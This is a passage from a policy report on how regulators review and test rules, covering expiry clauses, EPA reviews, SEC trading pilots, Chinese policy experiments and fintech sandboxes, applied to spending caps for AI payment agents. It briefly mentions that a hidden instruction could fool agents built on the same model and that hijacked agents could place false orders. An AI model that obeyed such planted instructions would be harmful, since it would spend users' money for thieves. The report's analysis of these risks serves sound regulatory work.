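The most developed of the five programmes deals with air quality. Since the late 1970s, federal law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists first summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside experts checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. This order helps keep arguments about cost from influencing the scientific summary.

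EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered the agency to proceed. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. The reviews changed which soot and dust particles EPA measured. It first limited all airborne particles, then focused on those smaller than 10 micrometres and later on those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles more strongly to illness. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform the coming reviews.

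The survey is old, and McCray and colleagues found their cases by asking around, so five out of 32 is not an estimate for all American regulation. The true share may be lower, since people asked for examples of planned revision tend to mention the best ones they know. The air quality programme still shows what the EU's ledger pilot lacked. EPA had evidence from people exposed to many different levels of pollution, and outsiders could go to court when the agency did nothing.

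### Do expiry dates force a decision?

An expiry date looks stronger than a duty to review because the rule lapses if nobody renews it. Whether this leads to an evaluation seems to depend on who would be harmed by the lapse and how much work the review takes.

Roaming charges are an encouraging example. In 2007 the EU capped the price of a mobile phone call made in another member state at €0.49 a minute before tax, in a regulation due to expire in June 2010. Legislators renewed the regime in 2009, 2012 and 2022, and lowered the caps over time. Since June 2017 most travellers in the EU have paid no surcharge. Regulators collected prices from the phone companies throughout, so legislators had data for each renewal. Expiry would also have let the old charges return, which few politicians wanted to explain to voters.

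Expiry dates worked less well in American states. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws that would close public agencies on set dates unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. By 1990 about a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies.

Congress has sometimes renewed powers without much review. After the attacks of September 2001, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020, at times for only a few months, which left little time for evaluation.

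In the ledger pilot, the expiry date hindered the experiment because it mainly discouraged firms from investing in platforms that they might have to close. ESMA wanted to remove it for that reason. In theory, the threat of expiry should fall on whoever is holding up the revision. Only legislators could change this law, but expiry would do them little harm, while the operators would lose their business.

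Lawmakers could give a spending cap on agents a penalty default, so that if nobody has completed the review by the expiry date, the cap falls to a much lower figure until someone does.

### Where should the law keep the number?

The ledger cap has been slow to change largely because it is set in legislation that only the Parliament and the Council can amend. The 90-day interval was set in a delegated act, a lower level of law that the Commission can adopt under powers legislators have given it. The table compares these with three other places where a technical limit can be set. The times come from single cases, some unusually urgent, so they indicate an order of magnitude at best.

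| Instrument | Example | How long did a change take? | What protects outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The EU's €6 billion ledger cap | Over 17 months since the review, and unfinished | Elected legislators debate and vote |
| Delegated act | The EU's 90-day login interval | 21 months from proposal to effect | Legislators define the power and can veto its use; courts can annul the act |
| Regulator's rule | The UK's £100 contactless limit | Five weeks to make the rule, seven months more to reach the shops | Consultation, published reasons and court review |
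| Guidance | A recommended range for keeping logs | Potentially weeks | Few formal steps, but firms may depart from it |
| Technical standard named in a law | A future rule that refers to an agent protocol | About six months between MCP's planned releases; often years at official bodies | The standards body's own procedures, plus the lawmakers' choice of version |

Technical standards can be slow to arrive. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, note that the EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to official European standards, and that the Commission has not yet adopted the ones firms need.

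A law can refer to a fixed version of a standard or to whatever version is current. If it names the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026, the rule stays the same when newer versions come out, and firms may have to run outdated software to obey it. If it refers to the current version, the rule stays up to date, but MCP's maintainers can then change the legal duties of people who had no say in the change. Constitutional law in many countries restricts references to the current version for that reason.

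Legislators can divide the decision about a limit between instruments. The EU standard capped contactless payments at €50, and British card companies could raise their own limit from £30 to £45 within days because they stayed within that cap. For agents, a statute could state the aim, set a wide range for the spending cap and require firms to report their losses, while a regulator chose the figure within the range. Changing the figure would take weeks, and going outside the range would need a vote by the legislature.

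The Commission has similarly proposed to adjust the ledger pilot's new caps by delegated act. It would have to consider the risks to financial stability and whether the market had shown a need for the change. A few governments objected that the power was too broad and asked what would count as a market development. Their objection is reasonable, since loose conditions would let the Commission raise a safety limit because firms want more room. A tighter clause could tie each increase to a measured result, such as a year without a serious settlement failure.

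### Does the AI Act change too often?

Many parts of the AI Act provide for review, in addition to the annual sandbox reports. For instance, the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can amend that threshold by delegated act.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) presents this as a weakness. It argues that the Act is a space for perpetual experimentation and is therefore less stable than people would like to believe. Besides the burden of keeping up with changes, it objects that whoever designs the experiments also decides whose knowledge counts and who carries the risk while everyone else is learning. For example, the bakery's customers might bear the losses from a loose spending cap for two years before a review tightened it.

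Deckenbrunnen and colleagues defend some of the uncertainty. The Act's duties are abstract, and nobody can turn a phrase such as "appropriate human oversight" into software tests without trying several versions in practice. If regulators fix the details too early, they lose what developers and auditors would have learned. Learning can also happen separately in the technical tests, the standards or the Act, so adopting a better test need not mean amending the law. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim and acknowledge surveys in which firms report delaying investment because they don't know what the rules require.

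The sandboxes have not run long enough to test either view, and *Testbed Europe* cautions that much of the system exists only on paper. The Act's largest change so far came from outside its review process. The July 2026 amendments that moved the sandbox deadline also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Few sandboxes existed to supply evidence for the postponement. Many of the duties were due to apply on 2 August, and the postponement came into force on 27 July, so firms that had spent two years preparing got official confirmation of the extra time six days before the deadline. A fixed calendar of reviews would have spared them this instability.

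## How much can a regulator learn from a trial?

A review held on time can still go wrong if its evidence is weak. Suppose a regulator is about to review a rule that lets agents spend up to €20 without asking. Twenty firms have tried a €50 cap instead, with 1,000 agent payments each, and none of the 20,000 payments was fraudulent. This doesn't establish that €50 is safe, because fraud is rare enough for a trial of this size to miss. The firms volunteered and knew that the regulator was watching, so they may not have behaved like typical firms. Thieves may also have chosen targets outside the trial.

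### What 20,000 clean payments show

In the most favourable case, the payments are typical and independent, meaning that fraud in one makes fraud in another no more likely. If the true fraud rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no fraud in 20,000 payments is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/20,000, or 0.015%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound because, at any higher rate, more than 95% of such trials would find at least one fraud.

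The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But if agents come to make ten million payments a day, a rate of 0.015% would mean 1,500 frauds a day, and the trial cannot rule that out. To rule out more than ten a day, the regulator would need three million clean payments.

### Why 20 firms are not 20,000 tests

The payments are unlikely to be independent. All the agents at one firm run on the same software behind the same fraud checks, so a thief who finds a flaw can use it repeatedly. Statisticians measure how alike a firm's payments are with an intra-firm correlation, which is 0 if two payments at the same firm are no more alike than two at different firms, and 1 if all of a firm's payments turn out the same way.

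Suppose the correlation is 0.05. The usual correction divides the number of payments by 1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.05 = 50.95, so the 20,000 payments carry about as much information as 393 independent ones. The upper bound rises to 3/393, or about 0.76%, which would allow about 76,000 frauds among ten million daily payments.

Recording more payments from the same firms would hardly help. At this correlation, each firm contributes at most the equivalent of 20 independent payments, so 20 firms contribute at most 400, even if each makes a million. Doubling the number of firms would double the effective sample. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue similarly that, in the AI Act's sandboxes, what one participant learns is too weak a signal to change the law until somebody combines it with what others have learned.

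The correction also assumes that the firms are independent of each other, which is doubtful if they all build their agents on the same AI model. A hidden instruction that fools the bakery's agent may then fool all 20 firms' agents at the same time. In the extreme case, where any two of the 20,000 payments have a correlation of 0.05, even if different firms made them, the trial provides only as much information as about 20 independent payments, and the upper bound is about 14%. A regulator choosing participants should therefore consider how many different models the agents use, as well as how many firms take part. It should also ask how much of the evidence still applies after a developer updates the model.

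These corrections are approximate. The formula is designed to show how clustering widens the margin of error around an average, and it is less accurate when a trial has recorded no frauds. A trial without frauds also provides no way to estimate the correlation, so 0.05 is an assumption. With a correlation of 0.01, the bound for the 20 firms would be about 0.16% instead of 0.76%, so an honest report would give the range.

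### Volunteers who try harder than usual

The bounds also assume that the trial resembles ordinary use. Firms that apply for a sandbox probably have better fraud controls than other firms, and their first customers may be unusually careful. A baker who knows that a regulator will read the results may check each approval request properly. Thieves also behave differently, because a test with 200 customers offers little to steal. *The search for climate change and sustainability solutions*, an editorial by Hildén, Jordan and Huitema (2017), notes that small protected experiments can achieve more than people normally think possible, and that those that don't challenge existing rules may give a far too optimistic picture.

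The best evidence on how much this matters comes from China. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions had started since 1980. Typically, a ministry publishes guidelines and some provinces, cities or counties try the policy, often in several rounds. The central government then either adopts the policy nationwide, as it did in about 54% of cases, or quietly drops it.

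China's main planning body says that trial sites should be fairly representative. Wang and Yang found that the sites were richer than the rest of the country in 81% of experiments, compared with the roughly half expected if ministries chose sites at random. In half of the experiments, the difference between trial sites and other places was statistically significant at the 10% level.

Wang and Yang estimate that officials' incentives account for nearly half of the tilt towards richer places. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one saw no such benefit. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. About 40% of experiments accepted volunteers, and their sites were less representative than those the central government assigned. But assignment was also biased, as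 ministries gave about 29% more experiments to provinces where a new minister had previously worked.

Local governments also tried harder during a trial, spending about 5% more than usual in the policy's field. The increase was larger where leaders had more to gain. Places that adopted a policy only when it went nationwide did not raise their spending in the same way.

The central government did not fully allow for any of this. Wang and Yang show this using windfalls unrelated to the policies. Terrain and movements in interest rates brought some counties unexpected revenue from converting farmland for building. If such a windfall doubled a trial county's land revenue in a given year, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go nationwide. Once policies went nationwide, their average effect on economic growth was 74% smaller than at the trial sites. Places that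 resembled the trial sites gained more than others, so experiments in rich areas tended to produce policies that suited rich areas.

One reform shows how a biased sample can hide a policy's harms. It let provinces bypass cities and deal directly with county governments, and gave the counties more control over their finances. The first counties to try it were much richer than the rest, and richer counties gained from it. Poorer counties, most of which joined later, grew more slowly under it. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. If the government had decided after the first two years, it would have seen results mostly from counties that gained. It ended the experiment in 2015, after more than ten rounds in 1,246 counties, without extending it to the whole country.

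A payments regulator can't simply reduce its own results by 74%, because that figure concerns economic growth, which wasn't the aim of every policy, and Chinese officials face different incentives from banks. Wang and Yang also don't compare experimenting with not experimenting, and biased trials may still be better than none. A follow-up paper, *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), finds that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost.

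But similar causes exist in a sandbox. A bank that hopes for a licence or good publicity may assign its best engineers to the test and move them elsewhere once it ends. Letting firms decide who takes part can also be a way to influence the result. A regulator with the legal power to do so could instead draw participants at random from all the firms it supervises. It could also ask them to record the staff time they spend on the trial, and could measure the same outcomes again a year after every firm has adopted the rule.

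### When the comparison group changes too

Random assignment deals with many of these problems, since extra effort or luck should affect both groups about equally. But thieves can move between the groups. In the earlier example, half of merchants had a €20 cap and the rest a €50 cap. Suppose a gang would commit 100 frauds a month under either cap, but avoids the merchants with the lower one. The trial would record no frauds at €20 and 100 at €50. The lower cap would look like a complete success although it had prevented nothing, and if every merchant adopted it, the gang would still commit 100 frauds a month.

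The rule for one group changes what happens in the other, which statisticians call interference. It also occurs in trials of deworming drugs. Treated children infect fewer of their neighbours, so untreated people get healthier too, and comparing the two groups makes the drug look less useful than it is.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran into interference in one of the most careful regulatory experiments on record, which concerned short selling. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. From 1938, the "uptick rule" generally allowed a short sale only at a price above that of the last trade, or at the same price if the last price change had been upwards. The rule was meant to stop short sellers from driving a falling price down further.

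In May 2005 the SEC suspended the rule for about 1,000 stocks, a third of an index of 3,000. It ranked the index's stocks by trading volume and took every third one, which is close to random because a stock's exact rank has little to do with short selling. The SEC's chief economist called the remaining stocks a "natural control sample" in *Remarks Concerning the Pilot Analysis of Removing Pricing Restrictions on Short Sales* (Spatt, 2006). According to the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006), staff examined the effects on short selling, ease of trading, price swings and how efficiently prices absorbed information. The SEC extended the pilot to August 2007 to keep the pilot stocks exempt while it finished the analysis and decided on a rule.

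The pilot found no significant adverse economic outcomes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uptick Rule*. It led to a rule change more directly than most trials have. In July 2007 the SEC abolished the restriction for all stocks, and its *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) also barred exchanges from keeping their own versions.

*Potential Pilot Problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2019) later examined how aggressively short sellers traded on the New York Stock Exchange. An aggressive seller takes the best available price at once and pays part of the gap between the buying and selling prices, while a patient seller waits for a buyer and earns part of it. The table shows the change in what short sellers paid over the 20 trading days after each event, in hundredths of a percent of the share price.

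| Event | Stocks newly free of the rule | Comparison stocks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: a third of stocks become exempt | +1.9 | −1.6 | 3.5 |
| 2007: the remaining stocks become exempt | +3.8 | +1.1 | 2.7 |

Trading in the comparison stocks changed on both dates, even though the rule for those stocks did not. In 2005 short sellers apparently switched from the restricted stocks to the exempt ones. The usual comparison, which subtracts one group's change from the other's, therefore gave 3.5, although trading in the exempt stocks changed by only 1.9. In 2007 the same method gave 2.7, which understated the change by more than a quarter.

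The 2007 result probably arose because some traders sell a whole list of stocks at once, such as every stock in an index. They couldn't easily do so while the rule still covered two-thirds of the list. When the rule ended, they began selling all the stocks more aggressively, including those that had been exempt for two years. The SEC would not have seen this in a longer pilot, because the behaviour depended on every stock being exempt.

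Agents could easily produce the same effect. If only a third of the bakery's suppliers accept payments without confirmation, its agent still has to interrupt the baker during the weekly order. Once all of them do, the agent can place the whole order overnight, and a hijacked agent could place a false order just as quickly.

Boehmer and his co-authors are less sure of the changes in the comparison stocks than of the differences between groups, because they had to measure the changes by comparing one month with the next, and market conditions may have shifted. Adjusting for market conditions reduced the 1.1 to 0.8. They still regard randomised pilots as the cleanest way to evaluate a rule change, but urge designers to consider beforehand how a pilot might affect the control group.

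Share prices also mostly rose during the pilot, so it could reveal little about falling markets, which the rule was designed for. During the crash of 2008, many people blamed short sellers, and Harmon and Bar-Yam (2008) argued in *Technical report on the SEC uptick repeal pilot* that the SEC had analysed its data incorrectly. In 2010 the SEC brought back a narrower restriction, which applies to a stock only after its price has fallen by 10% in a day. Similarly, a trial of agent payments during a quiet year would reveal little about a year in which thieves discover a new way to steal.

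### A pilot that argued against the change

The SEC's next large experiment, the Tick Size Pilot, ran from October 2016 to September 2018. A tick is the smallest amount a quoted price can move, normally one cent. Some people thought a wider tick would make trading small companies' shares more profitable for dealers, and that this would encourage more companies to go public. In 2012 Congress told the SEC to study the question.

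The pilot covered companies worth no more than $3 billion. About 1,400 stocks kept the old rules, and about 1,200 others were divided among three test groups. In the first group, traders had to quote prices in steps of five cents. In the second, they generally had to trade in those steps too. The third group added a rule that favoured exchanges over private trading venues. Because each group had one more requirement than the group before it, researchers could separate the effects.

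The cost to investors was predictable for many stocks. If the gap between the buying and selling prices had been two cents, it now had to be at least five. An investor who buys at the higher price pays about half the gap, so the cost of trading rose from about 1 cent a share to at least 2.5 cents. Analysts of the data found wider gaps and more shares on offer at the quoted prices. The extra shares mainly helped people who trade in bulk. The SEC let the pilot expire and did not widen the tick. In 2024 it instead adopted a half-cent tick for many stocks that already traded with narrow gaps.

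This result was useful because the pilot probably spared investors a costly rule. But it provided little evidence on the question from Congress, which was about companies deciding whether to join the stock market. The SEC could assign only companies that were already listed, and few companies would decide whether to list because of a two-year trial. The EU's ledger pilot had a similar limitation, because regulators could not use it to observe the firms that its caps kept out.

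### The experiment that a court stopped

A third pilot never started. Many US exchanges pay brokers who post offers to trade and charge those who accept them. From 2005 the SEC capped the charge at $0.0030 a share. Critics said the payments tempted brokers to send orders to the exchanges where they earned most, even if customers got a worse deal. Defenders said the payments narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

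In December 2018 the SEC adopted the Transaction Fee Pilot to find out. It planned to choose 1,460 stocks at random, lower the cap to $0.0010 for half of them and ban the payments for the other half. All other stocks would serve as controls. The pilot would last one or two years, with data collected for six months before it and six months after.

Several exchanges sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the pilot in June 2020. *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020) holds that the SEC's general power to make rules did not let it impose "significant, costly, and disparate" requirements merely to collect data. "Rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve," the court wrote. The SEC had taken no position on whether the fees did harm and had proposed no remedy. It had said the pilot would succeed if it gave the market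 a shock large enough to measure. The exchanges also objected that the pilot left out their off-exchange rivals, which handled about a third of trading.

The ruling does not forbid all experiments. The court noted that Congress had ordered the Tick Size Pilot. It also distinguished a 1970 case in which it had let the communications regulator approve a two-year trial of a new telegram service, because that trial tested a feasible solution to a known problem. In a separate opinion, one of the three judges went further and said the SEC could run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress, provided it explained why there was a problem and how the rule would help (Sherry, 2020).

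Doctors randomise patients because they don't know which treatment is better, but the SEC lost the fee pilot case partly because it was just as neutral. A regulator can, however, be sure that a problem exists without knowing what limit to set. It could say that unauthorised payments by agents are costing users money, and that it intends to cap them and is testing limits of $20 and $50. That looks much more like a trial run of a rule, which the court said the fee pilot was not.

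A trial that relaxes a rule is probably safer in court than one that adds a burden. The short-sale pilot lifted a restriction from a third of stocks, whereas the fee pilot would have imposed new restrictions on companies that hadn't asked for them. Companies can also randomise many of their own settings without a regulator's permission. A regulator could ask them to share the results, although it would then hear only from companies that volunteered.

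In response, the SEC abandoned the experiment. It began an ordinary rule-making in 2022, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) recounts, and in 2024 adopted a cap of $0.0010 for most stocks. The court upheld that rule in October 2025. The SEC could therefore apply the cap to nearly the whole market, even though it had not been allowed to test the same cap on 730 stocks.

The 2020 decision concerned one American statute, and courts elsewhere may see such trials differently. The U.S. Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which makes an implied power to experiment harder to defend. A legislature could remove the doubt by writing that power into the law that gives the regulator authority over agents, and by limiting how long a trial may last and how much it may cost participants.

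### Which agent settings could a regulator test?

The table gives a suggested test for each of the ten agent infrastructure settings listed earlier. These suggestions are inferred from how the protocols work and how the stock market pilots went.

| Setting | Best available test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Payment value that needs confirmation | Random assignment of users | Thieves may look for users with the higher value |
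| Credential lifetime | Random assignment of credentials | Few thefts during the trial |
| Request limits | Random assignment of hours on each service | Refused agents may try again in the next hour |
| Identity check for each type of action | Random assignment of small sales | Dishonest buyers can retry until nobody checks |
| Revocation time | Staged rollout, network by network | Thieves move to networks that are still waiting |
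| Open mandates in use at once | Staged rollout of a new protocol version | Both sides of a sale must upgrade |
| Notice before a feature disappears | Staged changes, feature by feature | Features are few and differ from one another |
| Log retention | Study of stored logs, without a trial | Firms must keep the logs long enough |
| Delegation depth | Simulation | Real chains may behave differently |
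| Trigger for an emergency stop | Simulation | Nobody knows what the next emergency will look like |

Random assignment works best when the outcome is common. In the invented example of confirmation thresholds, users had to confirm 12% of payments at £100 and 4% at £200. A trial would need fewer than 200 independent payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the higher threshold doubled fraud from one payment in 10,000 to two, the trial would need about 235,000 payments in each group for the same chance of detecting the change. A regulator could therefore learn within days how often each threshold interrupts people, but might have to wait months to learn how it affects fraud.

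Assigning users at random within each firm helps, because a weakness in one firm's software then affects both groups. But it also lets thieves move easily between the groups. Boehmer and his co-authors point out that researchers can measure interference best when they have many separate groups and vary the share of each group under the new rule. For agent payments, the regulator might give the higher threshold to 20% of users in some towns and 80% in others. If users who keep the lower threshold suffer less fraud in the 80% towns, the thieves have probably moved to neighbours with the higher threshold. This design needs many towns whose residents mostly deal with local sellers, but online commerce has few such boundaries.

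Staged rollout suits settings that must be the same across a whole network. The regulator might require one payment network to revoke stolen credentials within a minute, then add another every three months in random order. Networks still waiting would be the comparison group, and the regulator could halt the rollout if wrongful cancellations rose. With only a handful of networks, chance would still strongly affect the results. In the last stage, thieves would have no slower network to turn to and the regulator would have no comparison group, so it should keep measuring after the rollout ends.

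Regulators may not need an experiment to decide how long firms should keep logs. If firms keep all their logs for two years, they can count how many disputes depended on a record that would have been deleted under a six-month limit.

Simulation is the only reasonable first test for delegation depth and emergency stops, because in a live trial the harm they are meant to prevent could spread through thousands of companies before anyone could end the trial. Engineers can build a model economy, hijack some of its agents and see how far false orders travel when authority can pass through two, five or ten agents. But they can test only the attacks and reactions they thought to include. *Experimentation* warns that, by the time people present the results, they tend to forget what the designers of the test setting left out.

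A regulator could rely less on simulations of emergency stops by starting with a sensitive trigger and a short pause. If the trigger halted a group of agents for two minutes whenever their orders looked odd, most stops would be false alarms, and each would delay some deliveries. But the regulator would soon have dozens of real stops to study, whereas a trigger set off only by a catastrophe would provide no evidence until one happened.

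## Do firms capture the sandboxes that supervise them?

Even a statistically sound trial can mislead a regulator if the participating firms chose the question or supplied the answers. But not all such influence is capture. The firms that tested Britain's draft stablecoin rules warned that small issuers might struggle to forecast redemptions, and they may well have been right. Showing that officials listened to firms and then agreed with them therefore doesn't prove capture.

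### Four routes of influence

The start-up whose agent pays the bakery's bills under £50 without asking could influence the regulator through admission to the sandbox, the choice of question to test, the evidence the firm supplies and the later careers of officials.

If a regulator admits a start-up and rejects a rival with an equally good agent, the start-up gets advice, publicity and perhaps a waiver that the rival lacks. To detect favouritism, researchers would need a list of all applicants, including those rejected. They could then check whether firms with well-known investors, or with former officials on their staff, got in more often than equally qualified firms without them.

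The start-up would probably want to test whether customers like automatic payment, while the baker might care more about how long a refund takes. Comparing successive drafts of the testing plan would show who proposed each measure and who had any removed.

During the test, the start-up both defines what a mistaken payment is and counts how many its agent makes. An outsider could compare that count with the number of refund claims at its customers' banks. The numbers would not match exactly, because people also dispute payments they merely regret, but a large gap would need an explanation.

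Finally, a case officer who hopes to work for the start-up has a reason to treat it leniently. Career records could show whether officers were more lenient with their future employers than with other firms. Even a clear pattern would not prove that the hope of a job caused the leniency, since an officer who sincerely admires new technology is more likely both to approve firms that develop it and to join one.

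### What is a place in the sandbox worth?

The more a place in a sandbox is worth, the more reason firms have to try to influence who is admitted. Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors estimated the value of a place in the FCA's sandbox, and summarise their study in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*. They collected data on the capital that UK fintechs raised from each investor between the start of 2014 and mid-2019, and on each firm's age, size, industry, location and chief executive's background.

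Cornelli and his co-authors compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that entered later. This is fairer than a comparison with firms that never got in, because the FCA eventually accepted both groups. Over the two years after entry, firms raised on average 15% more capital, or about $700,000. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by about half, from 6.1% to 9.2%.

The researchers attribute this to reduced uncertainty. Investors may not know whether a start-up's product is legal or what compliance will cost, and the FCA's guidance helps with both. In support, they report that smaller and younger firms gained more, and that first-time and foreign investors became more common. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance.

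Most of these patterns would also appear if investors treated admission as an endorsement, because the investors who know least about a firm would rely on an endorsement most. The result for legally trained chief executives is better explained by guidance, though investors may already have trusted those firms. Fundraising rose sharply around the time of entry, when tests could have revealed little about the products, which suggests that investors were responding to early advice or to the FCA's decision to admit the firm rather than to test results. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, quotes a later version of the study in which the researchers do not rule out that selection serves as a "stamp of approval".

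The two explanations have different implications for capture. A regulator can offer guidance to everyone, but an endorsement is valuable partly because other firms don't have it. Firms therefore have reason to compete for the regulator's favour. The FCA could separate the effects of guidance and endorsement by advising some randomly chosen entrants for six months before anyone announced their admission. If investors arrived only after the announcement, the endorsement would probably explain most of the gain.

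Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, doubt that firms gain much from entering a sandbox. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. Across the 38 pairs in their fundraising data, sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and their counterparts in 12.8%. But the sandbox firms did no better after entry than before, so the sandbox seemed to attract or select stronger firms rather than strengthen them.

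The sample is too small to refute Cornelli's result. In one of their main comparisons, Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entry lowered the quarterly chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points. Their statistics imply a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the estimate is consistent with the 3.1-point rise Cornelli and his co-authors found.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that other firms seemed to benefit. Two or three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of them raised money. One possible reason is that later firms could imitate those in the sandbox. Once a crowdfunding platform had agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms could expect the same treatment. These findings count against the fear that sandboxes help a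 few firms at their rivals' expense. They are weaker evidence that customers are protected, since an industry can also thrive because its regulator is too lenient.

### The critics' arguments

Knight and Mitchell raise the fear about rivals in *The Sandbox Paradox*. They argue that a sandbox must offer firms some relief to be useful, but that this relief privileges them over similar firms outside. Entry tests can make this worse. The FCA disfavours products with many comparable competitors, so it may turn away a firm with a good idea because another firm had it first. Knight and Mitchell also doubt that regulators are well placed to judge what is innovative. They do not claim that the privilege outweighs the benefits of sandboxes, and they acknowledge that they had little data on whether the problem was occurring.

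Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, worry more about the public. They accuse the FCA of "riskwashing", which they define by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product when it makes the product seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble a real effort to assess and reduce risk. They trace this to three features of the sandbox:

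- a test on a few selected customers cannot reveal what a product would do to the financial system;
- the regulator and the firm talk in private, so they can control what outsiders learn about the risks;
- officials help design the product's safeguards and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

The last point applies well to the start-up. A case officer who suggested the £50 limit may be slow to conclude that it was too high. But Brown and Piroska explain how riskwashing could happen and don't show that it did. They relied on the FCA's publications and secondary sources because the agency's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. They also say the sandbox can excuse a firm from holding a financial licence, although the FCA requires at least a restricted one.

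Allen worries about officials' attitudes. A regulator that has chosen and nurtured a firm becomes partly responsible for its success and may become its "cheerleader". Officials who get most of their information from industry may also adopt its outlook without any corrupt motive. Allen calls this cognitive capture, and the risk is greater when the technology is complex and the regulator has few experts of its own. Allen adds that officials who want "their" firms to succeed may be reluctant to share what they learn with other regulators.

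The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Canada. Allen cites research by Doug Sarro on securities regulators that used sandbox tools to supervise crypto trading platforms. The regulators kept using these tools long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one, or after consumers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention. Sarro thinks this lends "at least some weight" to the concern that sandboxes put innovators first. However, regulators who simply didn't understand crypto might have behaved the same way.

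### What firms say about the FCA

Allen takes the word "cheerleader" from Deirdre Ahern, but Ahern is more favourable to sandboxes. Ahern (2021) argues in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers* that sandboxes benefit both firms and regulators by filling a gap while fintech lacks a complete set of rules. This argument leaves out customers, but a regulator that sees a product early can at least ask for safeguards before millions of people use it.

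*Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation* (Fahy, 2022) offers the defenders better evidence. Fahy interviewed and surveyed firms about the FCA's sandbox, including some whose applications had failed, and they did not describe a regulator that gave way easily. Most found the process demanding, and several found it no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation. One said a firm's arguments "don't matter". Fahy saw no sign that the FCA assessed risks more superficially in the sandbox than elsewhere.

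Some newcomers thought the FCA deferred too much to established firms. They complained of an apparent requirement to give customers all their documents on paper, which prevented them from testing purely digital products. They said this was a custom that suited the older firms, not a law. If they were right, established firms had influenced the regulator before the newcomers arrived, and a sandbox more open to newcomers might have reduced capture.

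But the firms did influence how the FCA applied its rules. The FCA sets broad principles and expects each firm to work out how to meet them. One participant described having to write the plan, the test cases and the list of risks for an idea with no precedent. In practice, firms drafted much of the detailed standard the FCA would hold them to. Fahy warns that this can weaken protection for the public. Several firms also said the FCA had used their tests to form its position on a technology. If the start-up were the first to propose what counts as consent to an agent's payment, its answer might become the starting point for other firms' answers.

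Fahy also found that admission to the sandbox alone, before any test, sometimes convinced other companies that a product was safe. One firm took a hesitant insurer to meet the FCA, and the insurer then agreed to go ahead. The FCA may have corrected an exaggerated fear, or it may have lent its reputation to an untested product. Fahy concludes that the research can neither confirm nor refute the charge of riskwashing.

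Interviews with firms could hardly settle whether they have captured the FCA's sandbox. A firm that had received a favour would have little reason to mention it, and a rejected firm might see favouritism where there was none. The FCA holds most of the records that could settle the question and does not have to publish them. Hellmann and colleagues compared participants with similar firms, not with rejected applicants. Both funding studies tracked what happened to firms, so they can't be used to find out where case officers later worked. The lack of proven capture is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox is free of it.

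### Which designs are most exposed?

Some designs give officials fewer chances to favour particular firms. Australia's first sandbox let any firm that met its conditions start testing after notifying the regulator. Knight and Mitchell report that Utah's fintech sandbox counted a competitor's participation in an applicant's favour, the opposite of the FCA's approach. The table compares four designs.

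| Design | How does a firm get in? | Can a rival get the same treatment? | Who judges the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Regulatory Sandbox | A panel of FCA staff selects it | Only by applying, and having many similar products on the market counts against it | The FCA, from the firm's report |
| Australia's exemption, 2016–2020 | It notifies the regulator that it qualifies | Yes, if it qualifies | The regulator, if the firm sends a report |
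| EU AI Act sandboxes | The national authority accepts its application | By applying under common EU rules | The authority, in an exit report |
| Proposed US SANDBOX Act | An agency approves, fails to answer or loses an appeal | Automatically eligible to apply only for waivers that the White House requested | A White House office, mostly from the firm's reports |

Australia's design gives firms almost no opportunity to capture the regulator through admission decisions, but it also gives officials less chance to stop a dangerous trial before it begins. In 2020 the regulator added an innovation test that it applies before a firm can start.

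### Waivers by silence

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the last scheme in the table in the U.S. Congress, the *SANDBOX Act* (2025). It would let companies that develop or use AI apply for waivers of federal agencies' rules, including rules that a statute requires the agencies to make. The process would work as follows:

1. A company applies to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It names the rules it wants waived, and explains the benefits and risks.
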